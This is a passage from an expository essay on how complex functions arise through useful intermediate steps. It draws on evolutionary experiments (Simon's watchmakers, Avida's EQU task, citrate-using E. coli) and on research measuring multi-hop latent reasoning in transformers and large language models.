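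*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) mentions one physical reason to expect hierarchies in natural data. Many natural processes work through a series of scales, with mostly local interactions between one scale and the next. This could explain why targets decompose into small functions, but it does not guarantee that the lower-level functions correlate with the label.

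Where the assumptions of the theorem by Malach and colleagues hold, successful training is more direct evidence that a first approximation existed. The theorem cannot explain why real-world tasks have one, and this evidence is available only for tasks on which training has succeeded. Researchers also tend to study and publish those tasks, so the known successes may overstate how often tasks in general have a first approximation.

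Bardone and Goldt compared their artificial task with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They cite earlier work in which removing higher-order statistics from the CIFAR-10 training images lowered test accuracy by up to 65 per cent. When the hidden variables in the artificial task were independent, networks went through long plateaus before using such statistics. On the photographs, the test loss fell smoothly and the network soon began to use them. The artificial task produced a similarly smooth curve when its hidden variables were correlated.

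A smooth training curve is what one would expect if easy features in photographs lead to harder ones, but it has other possible causes. A real task may contain many separate patterns that the network learns at different times, and their individual drops could average out. *The staircase property* cites another observation that fits the first explanation, that on many real data sets simple networks first learn roughly a linear classifier and then gradually improve on it. This supports the lowest step of the staircase more than the later ones. Nobody can yet calculate the leap of a task such as recognising photographs, because the calculation requires an explicit formula for the label.

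## How natural selection builds complex functions

Nobody can calculate how much natural data reward partial solutions, but biologists have studied a similar question since 1859, and some have rerun evolution with different rewards. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin argued that natural selection could have formed the eye, though he admitted that the idea seemed absurd. A long series of simpler eyes could lead to it, as long as each one helped its owner and offspring inherited the small differences. He found such gradations among living crustaceans and their relatives, from a nerve coated with pigment to eyes with lens-shaped parts. He wrote that his theory "would absolutely break down" if anyone found a complex organ that could not have formed through many slight modifications.

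### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) used a parable to estimate how much intermediate stages matter. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, each make watches of 1,000 parts, and the chance of an interruption is $p=0.01$ for each part added. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

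Let $S_k$ be the average number of steps needed to put together $k$ parts without interruption. The last part takes $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average, and each attempt requires the other $k-1$ parts to be in place, so

$$S_k=\frac{1+S_{k-1}}{1-p},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad S_k=\frac{(1-p)^{-k}-1}{p}.$$

Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps to finish a watch. Hora assembles 111 units at about 10.6 steps each, or 1,174 steps in total, so he is 1,973 times faster. Simon calculated that Hora was about 4,000 times faster. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996) attributes the error to Simon comparing the work lost per interruption when he should have compared the work lost per finished assembly.

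The advantage depends strongly on $p$. When the chance of an interruption at each part is one in ten, Hora needs about 2,070 steps and Tempus about $6\times10^{46}$. The time grows exponentially with the size of the largest unit that must be assembled without interruption, but only in proportion to the number of units.

Simon concluded that how long evolution takes depends critically on how many stable intermediate forms exist, though he called his assumptions unrealistic and did not take the numbers seriously. The parable also leaves out the search for parts. Both watchmakers know which part comes next, but a population has to find each part by random mutation and usually keeps it only if it helps.

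### The EQU experiment

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested the role of useful intermediates with digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, inside a software system called Avida. Each program's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 possible kinds. Programs compete for processing time, which serves as their energy. A program that performs certain logic functions on numbers from its environment receives more processing time, so it reproduces faster.

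The hardest of these functions was EQU ("equals"). The program reads two strings of 32 bits and must output 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. With bits written as $\pm1$, this is the product $x_1x_2$ from the two-bit example, computed at 32 positions at once. The program is rewarded only if all 32 bits are correct. The relevant inputs are known here, so the difficulty is in putting the program together. The only logical instruction is *nand*, which returns 0 if both its input bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

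Programs also earned energy for performing eight simpler functions. The reward doubled with each additional nand operation a function needed, from a factor of 2 for NOT and NAND to 16 for NOR and XOR, and 32 for EQU. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but perform none of the nine functions, and evolved for about 16,000 generations.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
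|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row tried 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned energy, so a lack of attempts does not explain their failure. With no successes in 50 populations, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 0 and 23 successes. The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each of them, so no single simpler function or pair of simpler functions was indispensable.

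Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change, when the program had 60 instructions. Deleting any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed EQU, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU by connecting parts that selection had already preserved for other reasons.

Of the 111 changes on the path to EQU, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The change immediately before EQU destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, EQU disappeared as well, so it depended on the harmful mutation. Of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, five had a harmful mutation immediately before it appeared, and in three of those EQU depended on that mutation.

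One could object that the researchers biased the experiment by rewarding functions that lead to EQU. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that the experiment confirms how much depends on them. That is a fair answer, but the experiment shows only what happens when an environment rewards simpler functions, and cannot show how often natural environments do so.

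However, nobody has to design the scale of rewards. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) gave no extra energy for harder functions but added parasites, which could infect any host that shared a function with them. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. The parasites could still infect hosts that used earlier functions, so hosts could escape only by finding new ones, which were usually harder. When the researchers stopped the parasites from evolving, hosts became less complex than with evolving parasites, but still more complex than with no parasites.

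Useful behaviour can also arise without being rewarded directly. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) evolved programs that gained energy for following a path and lost some for leaving it. One of 50 populations evolved programs that could count their steps. On the right-turning paths they had evolved on, counting let them turn round at the end without stepping off. Counting failed on right-turning paths of unfamiliar length.

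### Building on a growing stock of parts

A similar result holds when the search combines whole parts. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) studied how technologies build on earlier ones. They used logic circuits because, as Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution*, a computer could hardly judge whether combining papermaking with a chemical process would be useful. Their program wired existing circuits together at random and compared each result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. A circuit that met a need became a part for later combinations.

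Starting from simple gates, some runs produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and nine outputs, and there are about $10^{177{,}554}$ functions of that size, so a search without intermediate goals could not have found it in a few hundred thousand steps. Arthur and Polak found that complicated circuits appeared only after simpler ones had met needs of their own, and they noted that this agrees with the findings of Lenski and colleagues. Reuse is easier in their model than in biology, because each finished circuit is added to the stock whole and no later mutation can damage it.

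### Partial credit from learning

Learning during an organism's life can reward a partly correct genome even if the environment does not. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated organisms with 20 possible neural connections. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) settings had any value. Without learning, evolution can do no better than random search.

Their organisms had three versions of each gene: connection present, connection absent, and undecided. An organism could try 1,000 random settings of its undecided connections during its life and stopped if it found the right one. Its fitness was $1+19n/1000$, where $n$ is the number of trials it had left. The formula gives these averages for organisms whose decided connections are all correct:

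| Undecided connections | Chance of finding the setting | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 |

Learning creates a slope around what had been a single point of high fitness. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to an incomplete and otherwise useless set of the genes. Offspring inherit the genes that made learning quicker, but not what their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. The effect weakens near the peak because an organism with five undecided connections is almost as fit as one with none, so there is little selection pressure to fix the last few genes.

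The method also needs a first generation with some organisms close enough to learn. Each gene had a 50% chance of starting undecided and a 25% chance of starting wrong, so about three organisms in a population of 1,000 had no wrong genes. With 100 connections instead of 20, only about one organism in three trillion would have no wrong genes.

### Which functions can evolve

Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) gave the question a mathematical form. An organism responds to conditions $x$ with $r(x)=\pm1$, and an ideal function $f(x)$ gives the best response. Performance is the average $\mathbb{E}[f(x)r(x)]$ over the conditions the organism meets. In each generation, a limited number of mutants compete on an approximate measure of performance. If some mutants are clearly better than the parent, one of them takes over. Otherwise, a variant that performs about as well as the parent takes over,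 possibly the parent itself. A class of functions is evolvable if this process comes close to any ideal function in the class using numbers of generations, mutants and experiences that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs.

Conjunctions, which are true only when all of certain inputs are true, show why some targets are easy to evolve. Suppose the ideal function depends on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, while $x_4$ is irrelevant and all inputs are random. The table gives the share of conditions in which an organism responds correctly if it computes the same kind of function on the inputs listed.

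| Inputs the organism uses | Ideal function is a conjunction | Ideal function is a parity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| $x_4$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| $x_1,x_4$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, mutations that add, remove or exchange one input can improve performance step by step. Even a wrong input is better than no input, and exchanging it for a right one improves performance again. Valiant proved that conjunctions of this kind can evolve when the inputs are independent and equally likely to be true or false. In the right-hand column, performance stays the same until the last row.

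Representing the function differently does not help with parity. In *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms*, Vitaly Feldman (2008) proved that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when a statistical query learner can learn it using only correlations with the label. The lower bounds for parity therefore apply to every mechanism in Valiant's model, whatever its mutations. EQU is consistent with these bounds because it is a parity of two known inputs, which involves no large search.

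Feldman also showed that, for any fixed distribution of conditions, whatever an ordinary statistical query learner can learn efficiently can also evolve, despite the restriction. But *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) proves that no single mechanism can evolve conjunctions under every distribution when selection uses Valiant's measure of performance. Feldman's positive results show what some set of mutations could achieve, and they do not imply that real genomes mutate in the required way.

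### Crossing gaps without a reward

Populations sometimes acquire a function whose first mutation brings no benefit. Suppose a function needs two mutations, each of which occurs with probability $\mu$ per birth, in an asexual population of $N$ individuals. Having both mutations raises fitness by a fraction $s$, so a new double mutant has a chance of about $s$ of spreading rather than dying out by chance.

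If the first mutation is neutral, its carriers usually disappear within a few generations. With probability about $1/T$ they last for $T$ generations, by which time there are about $T$ of them and they have had about $T^2$ births between them. A successful double mutant becomes likely once $T^2\mu s\approx1$, so each first mutant has a chance of about $1/T=\sqrt{\mu s}$ of leading to the new function. About $N\mu$ first mutants arise per generation, and the waiting time is therefore

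$$t_{\text{neutral}}\approx\frac{1}{N\mu\sqrt{\mu s}}.$$

If the first mutation instead lowers fitness by a fraction $\delta$, its carriers leave only about $1/\delta$ descendants in total before they die out, which gives

$$t_{\text{harmful}}\approx\frac{\delta}{N\mu^2 s}.$$

If both mutations have to occur in a single birth, the time is $1/(N\mu^2s)$. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004), in *Stochastic Tunnels in Evolutionary Dynamics*, and Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys*, derive such results with more care. For ten million individuals, $\mu=10^{-8}$ and $s=\delta=0.01$, ignoring constants, the waiting times in generations are:

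| Effect of an incomplete set | Two mutations | Three mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Each mutation helps | A few thousand | A few thousand |
| Neutral | 1 million | 30 million |
| Each mutation lowers fitness by 1% | 1 billion | $10^{15}$ |
| No use unless all occur in one birth | 100 billion | $10^{19}$ |

Requiring three mutations instead of two makes the wait about 30 times longer if the incomplete sets are neutral, but a million times longer if they are slightly harmful. In the lower three rows, the wait is a tenth as long in a population ten times larger. The neutral formula for two mutations doesn't hold for populations smaller than about $1/\sqrt{\mu s}$, or 100,000 individuals. In these populations, the first mutation usually has to spread to everyone by chance (neutral drift), which happens about once in $1/\mu=100$ million generations regardless of population size.

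A given instruction in Avida changes into a particular other one with a probability of about $10^{-4}$ per copy, while a given DNA letter in the bacterium *E. coli* mutates about once in ten billion copies. Harmful intermediate steps that digital organisms get past easily, like those toward EQU, may therefore stop bacteria for a very long time.

A change in the environment can remove a fitness valley. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, studied programs in which EQU shared instructions with the simpler function AND. When the environment penalised AND but still rewarded EQU, some populations lost AND and then reached a higher level of EQU. Losing AND would otherwise have been harmful, but the penalty made it beneficial.

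### Bacteria that learned to use citrate

The best-documented biological case comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski started in 1988 with 12 flasks of *E. coli*. The bacteria live on a small daily supply of glucose. Their medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. According to National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old*, the lab freezes a sample from each flask every 500 generations and can revive it later.

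One E. coli population evolved the ability to grow on citrate after more than 30,000 generations in which none could. In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) asked whether this took one extremely rare mutation or an ordinary one that worked only after earlier changes. They restarted evolution from frozen samples. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among nine trillion from the population's first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, so at least one preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. According to *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008), the ability depended on the population's genetic background, not on a lucky set of simultaneous mutations.

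*E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off when oxygen is present. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic Analysis of a Key Innovation*, used sequencing to find the source of the new ability. A stretch of DNA had been copied so that a second *citT* gene sat next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Both the gene and the switch had existed for other purposes. The first citrate users grew poorly on citrate, and further mutations, including extra copies of the new arrangement, improved their growth.

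One earlier change was probably beneficial on its own. In *Fine-Tuning Citrate Synthase Flux*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) identified a mutation that helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product of glucose, and also helped the first, weak citrate users survive. So at least part of the preparation did not rely on neutral drift.

How long the gap lasts also depends on how much a weak first version helps in its environment. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, gave *E. coli* citrate with very little other food. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains, in some cases within 12 generations, which suggests that evolving the ability is not inherently improbable. Lenski's flasks received fresh glucose every day, so a cell that could barely use citrate gained little from doing so.

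### Irreducible complexity and the reuse of parts

Supporters of intelligent design argue that some biological systems could not have evolved in steps. In *Darwin's Black Box*, the biochemist Michael Behe (1996) calls a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when any one is removed. On this view, selection could not have favoured such a system's predecessors, because a version with a part missing would have been useless.

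A system that now needs every one of its parts could still have evolved gradually, because an incomplete version may be useless for the current function but useful for another. The first EQU program in the detailed case fits Behe's definition, because it needed each of 35 instructions, yet all its ancestors are known. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, quotes Lenski's view that new features arise by co-opting structures that previously served other functions, provided the environment favours some of the transitional forms.

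Darwin made this argument in 1859. He pointed to organs that do two jobs, such as the swim bladder, which keeps a fish afloat and in some species also helps it breathe. Selection could then specialise the organ for either job. Darwin thought that swim bladders had turned into lungs, whereas biologists now think that lungs came first, but in both accounts an organ changed from one function to another. A part that only improves a system at first may also become essential later, once other parts change to depend on it.

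The reply refutes the claim that such systems cannot evolve, but it does not establish how any particular organ evolved. Some biologists also doubt how much can be learned from digital organisms. O'Neill quotes Francisco Ayala, who objects that computers only return what people put into them, and Paul Rainey, who objects that Avida captured little of the changing ecology in which real selection takes place. Ayala's objection does not apply to the citrate case, but that case involved far fewer changes than the evolution of an eye.

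### Selection compared with gradient descent

Selection acts on whole variants, while a gradient measures the effect of infinitesimal changes. In the product model with two parts, gradient descent never moves if both numbers start at zero. A mutation that sets both to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.49, and selection can keep it. In four of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the decisive step was a double mutation. Selection can also work with all-or-nothing rewards, such as the one for EQU, which have no useful slope. A population keeps many variants at once, including neutral and mildly harmful ones, whereas gradient descent updates a single set of weights.

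Gradient descent makes up for this with much better information about small changes. One gradient gives the best direction for changing all the weights together. A random change to a million weights typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.001 with that direction, so selection has to test many variants to make the same progress.

The two processes become similar when mutations are small and numerous. Russell Lande (1979), in *Quantitative Genetic Analysis of Multivariate Evolution*, showed that the average traits $\bar z$ of a population then change by

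$$\Delta\bar z=G\,\nabla\ln\bar W,$$

where $\bar W$ is average fitness and the matrix $G$ describes the heritable variation. This is a gradient step, except that $G$ favours directions in which the population already varies.

Finite jumps help less as the number of missing parts grows. If six parts all start at zero and each mutates to 0.1, their product is only $10^{-6}$. If fitness rises by the same amount as the loss falls, this advantage is one in a million. In a population of size $N$, selection cannot reliably overcome random drift when an advantage is much smaller than $1/N$. The population would therefore need roughly a million individuals for selection to favor the six changes reliably, even after they had occurred together by chance.

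## What each extra step costs neural networks in data and training time

Each look-up added to a chain can multiply the training data a network needs by about ten, even if the training text states every fact in the chain. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured this increase in small transformers modelled on GPT-2, each trained from scratch on text about invented people. The text stated each fact separately, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and included questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The network had to answer immediately with one name, without chain of thought. The test questions combined the same facts in ways that the training questions had not.

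The larger dataset had 500 people in five groups of 100, and 20 relations that each led from a person in one group to a person in the next. Questions started in the lowest group, so there were $100\times20^2=40{,}000$ possible two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions. The base amount of training data was 20,000 questions, half the number of possible two-hop questions. The smaller dataset had 250 people, 10 relations and a base amount of 4,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for different multiples of the base amount. Dashes mark amounts that would have used up all the questions.

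| Task | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 50× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dataset, two hops | 99.9 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Larger dataset, three hops | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 94.6 | 100 | – | – |
| Larger dataset, four hops | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 100 |
| Smaller dataset, two hops | 99.8 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Smaller dataset, three hops | 5.7 | 12.6 | 99.9 | 100 | – | – | – |
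| Smaller dataset, four hops | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |

If 80 per cent accuracy counts as success, two, three and four hops required 1, 10 and 100 times the base amount on the larger dataset, and 1, 5 and 20 times on the smaller one. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which is reasonable but based on only three chain lengths and widely spaced amounts. Four hops on the larger dataset could require anywhere between 50 and 100 times the base amount, and two hops might require less than the base amount.

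Networks with less data trained for as many steps as the others on the same task (20,000, or 40,000 for four hops on the larger dataset) and saw each question more often, so they did not fail from too little training. Having more distinct questions also sped up training. After 5,000 steps on three hops, accuracy was 100 per cent with 20 times the base amount of data and 10 per cent with 10 times. The problem persisted in networks already trained on ordinary text and in larger networks with up to 770 million parameters, but training on shorter questions first reduced the four-hop requirement to five times the base amount.

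### More steps or more combinations

A longer chain has more steps and allows more combinations of relations. On the larger dataset, the number of combinations grows from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. To find out whether steps or combinations matter more, Yao and colleagues kept the chain at four hops and limited how many relations could appear in the first two positions. When each of those positions had only one possible relation, the base amount of data was enough. The amount needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations, and they conclude that it is driven by the number of combinations.

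With the first two relations fixed, there are again 40,000 possible questions, as many as in the two-hop task. But fixing them also makes the task easier, because the same two relations always lead from a given person to the same person two groups up. A network could therefore store both steps as a single look-up with 100 entries. The experiment shows that a four-hop question need not require a lot of data or training time, but it does not fully separate the effect of extra combinations from the effect of extra steps.

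The networks learned a general method rather than memorising the combinations, but only after seeing a very large number of examples. On the larger dataset, they succeeded with training data that covered half of all two-hop questions, a quarter of the three-hop questions and an eighth of the four-hop questions. Each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by ten and the number of possible questions by twenty.

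### One look-up per layer

Yao and colleagues examined a network that had learned the four-hop task and found that linear classifiers could identify every person in the chain from the network's internal vectors at the last position before the answer. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the vector at one layer with the vector from a question whose chain differed by only one person. Changing the first person reached had its largest effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later ones mattered in deeper layers. The network was looking up one fact after another in successive layers.

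This method needs more layers for longer chains. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$, assuming that the attention pattern does not depend on the person the question starts from:

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of hops, $p$ the number of bits per value, $d$ the width of the network and $H$ the number of attention heads. The bound holds for the worst choice of relations and grows in proportion to $k$, but it is very weak. The smallest GPT-2 has $d=768$ and $H=12$, so with 32-bit values the denominator is about 2.4 million, and the bound rules out a single layer only for chains of more than 2.4 million hops. The experiments that replaced vectors are much better evidence that depth matters for short chains.

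The layered look-up also suggests why composition still takes a lot of data and training time to learn when the training text states the individual facts. Each fact is useful on its own, but the sentence "Robert's teacher is William" only trains the network to find William when the word "Robert" appears in the text. A two-hop question never names Robert, so an early layer has to produce an internal vector for him, and a later layer has to use that vector to look up his teacher. If the network stores the fact only in its early layers, the later layer cannot look it up, and training on the single-fact sentence does not push the network to store a second copy in its later layers.

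### Delayed generalisation on two-hop questions

Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the effect of this missing copy in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained a transformer on a large set of single facts and on two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of those facts. The remaining 5 per cent appeared only as single facts. As with parity, the network grokked, answering new two-hop questions about the 95 per cent correctly only long after it had memorised the training questions. But it never learned to combine facts from the remaining 5 per cent. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026), the trained network used its lower layers to find the intermediate item, called the bridge, and its upper layers to look up the answer from it.

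Venuto and Venuto tested whether the problem was the position of the facts in the input. They kept the architecture and the two-hop questions the same, but also presented each single fact with a placeholder in front, so that its relation appeared where the second relation appears in a two-hop question. On a graph of 200 items and 20 relations, the network then learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop question. Without the change, accuracy on these combinations was close to zero.

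Three variations show that the new format was not enough by itself:

- When only the facts absent from two-hop questions appeared in the new format, the network still could not combine them.
- When only some of those facts appeared in it, the network learned some of the combinations.
- When the researchers removed all two-hop questions, the network did not learn to combine any facts.

The two-hop questions apparently taught the network to combine facts, and the shared format let it combine facts it had only seen alone. These results are all for short symbolic sequences, where the researchers knew which position to use for the second hop. Ordinary text has no such fixed position.

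In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues found the same limit with facts in ordinary English. They trained language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. A model answered questions about one fact, such as someone's date of birth, with 97 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy on two-hop questions, which combine two facts, was only about 1 per cent. Larger models, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better.

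They then added two-hop statements about one group of people to the training text, in nine different formats. After further training on questions about three quarters of that group, the best format gave 76 per cent accuracy on two-hop questions about the rest of the group. For people who had never appeared in a two-hop statement, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent with every format. Three-hop accuracy was equally low for everyone, so learning to combine two facts did not help the model combine three. Formats that always named the bridge did not help by themselves, perhaps because the model could then link adjacent names in the text without finding the bridge internally.

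### Using the same layers more than once

A network can also use its stored facts in a later step by passing its internal vectors through the same block of layers several times, as a recurrent-depth transformer does. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) used a four-layer block to repeat the test with facts that never appear in two-hop questions.

With a single pass, the network is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it failed on those facts however long it trained. It succeeded after about 7,000 epochs with two passes and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, often found the bridge but then failed to look up the second fact, so the extra computation does not explain the difference.

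Learning still came late and in three stages. The recurrent network first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new questions about facts it had already seen combined, and finally learned to combine facts it had not seen combined. The third stage did not begin until accuracy in the second was nearly perfect.

Kohli and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on much longer chains, adding the next length whenever accuracy on the current one reached 95 per cent. One network took more than 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops. It then progressed to 19 hops, taking roughly 8,000 steps or fewer for each additional hop. The researchers interpret this as a long search for the rule of composition, followed by fast reuse of it.

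The data for each chain length also stayed fixed at 15,000 questions, although the 200 items and 10 relations allow $2\times10^{21}$ different 19-hop questions. Composition therefore does not always require the tenfold increases that Yao and colleagues measured. A network that can reuse a step does not have to learn it again for each position in the chain. The comparison is not exact, however, because the recurrent network learned shorter chains first, which also reduces the data an ordinary transformer needs.

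Reuse has limits too. A network trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 hops could answer 19-hop questions only if it ran more than eight passes at test time. Beyond a certain number of passes, its confidence in the right answer fell again.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) varied the number of passes a network makes on tasks of known depth. One task was to decide whether a path connects two points of a graph, when each pass could move information only to neighbouring points. Accuracy stayed at chance until the network had as many passes as the task required, then rose abruptly to nearly perfect. More training data cannot help a network that has too few passes, because the information never reaches where it is needed. Accuracy also rose with more passes on nested logic expressions and on relations described in text, but gradually, and on the text it levelled off well below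 100 per cent.

#### Intermediate steps in internal vectors

Extra computation does not guarantee that a network works through every step. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a latent reasoning model, which produces a series of internal vectors before its answer instead of written steps. The task was to start from a number and repeatedly multiply it by the next input, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. For two and three hops, Liang and Pan could read every intermediate result from the internal vectors. From four hops on, they could usually read only the last one or two.

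The model had six of these vectors, enough to store every intermediate result in chains of up to seven hops, so a shortage of positions does not explain why the steps disappeared at four. Liang and Pan attribute the disappearance to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders modulo 50, which erases most of the information from earlier steps. Of the 50 possible multipliers, 30 merge different results, so a model can often do without the early steps. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number, only multiplication by zero lost information. The model could no longer take this shortcut, and its accuracy fell.

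### What pretrained models can do without writing steps

Large language models are trained on far more varied text than these small networks, including text that combines many facts. This makes their successes harder to interpret, because the answer to a two-hop question may have appeared directly in the training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by teaching existing models invented facts. The models, which included GPT-4o, could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training. One would expect this if broad training stores familiar facts in a form that later layers can use, while a short period of additional training does not store new facts that way.

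Other work supports the idea that pretrained models often retrieve the bridge too late or fail to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model retrieved the correct bridge but its higher layers did not use it. Venuto and Venuto describe an experiment in which Biran and colleagues (2024) copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, so the model could attempt the second lookup again. This corrected the answers to up to 66 per cent of the two-hop questions that the model had got wrong.

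Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested newer models on combinations of real facts that are unlikely to occur together in text. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The models had to answer immediately. In some tests, the question was followed by filler (a count from 1 to 300), which gives the model more positions to compute with but no information about the answer.

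| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain this, since Claude Opus 4.5, which is closely related to one of these models, correctly answered 99.7 per cent of the single-fact questions, and 96.8 per cent of the multi-hop questions when it could reason first. The Gemini results are less certain because reasoning can't be turned off in that model. Greenblatt discarded answers with visible reasoning and estimated a little under a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results.

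The limit has since risen to roughly four or five hops without written steps for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. GPT-6 Astra can do this even when some of the facts are fairly rare. The post suggests that running the same layers repeatedly may especially help with this kind of reasoning, which agrees with the results for small recurrent networks. The hop counts are rough estimates of where each model begins to fail and are not directly comparable with the percentages above.

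#### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

*ImplicitHop* (2026) compares how well models combine facts from memory and facts given in the prompt. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12 per cent of those with four or more hops, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 misleading chains, all three correctly answered at least 94 per cent of questions with up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29 per cent and the other two models' to chance. Attention can fetch a fact from the prompt at any layer, whereas a fact stored in the weights may be available only at some layers. That would explain why stating the facts in the prompt helps so much with short chains but does not remove the limit on length.

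Models do not automatically acquire even the easier skill. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens (pieces of text) and tested them before any further training. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of those other three. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. The eight-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50 per cent of the time, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. No other model reliably did better than guessing.

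The models in *ImplicitHop* do much better on longer chains, so later training or greater size can evidently produce the ability to follow them. But a trillion tokens of ordinary text seem to contain little training signal for this ability. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training, before the model forms internal representations that do not support them.

### How all-or-nothing scores make gains look sudden

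A longer chain also offers more chances to make a mistake. If each of $k$ steps is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability $p^k$.

| Accuracy per step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 66% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 90% | 61% |

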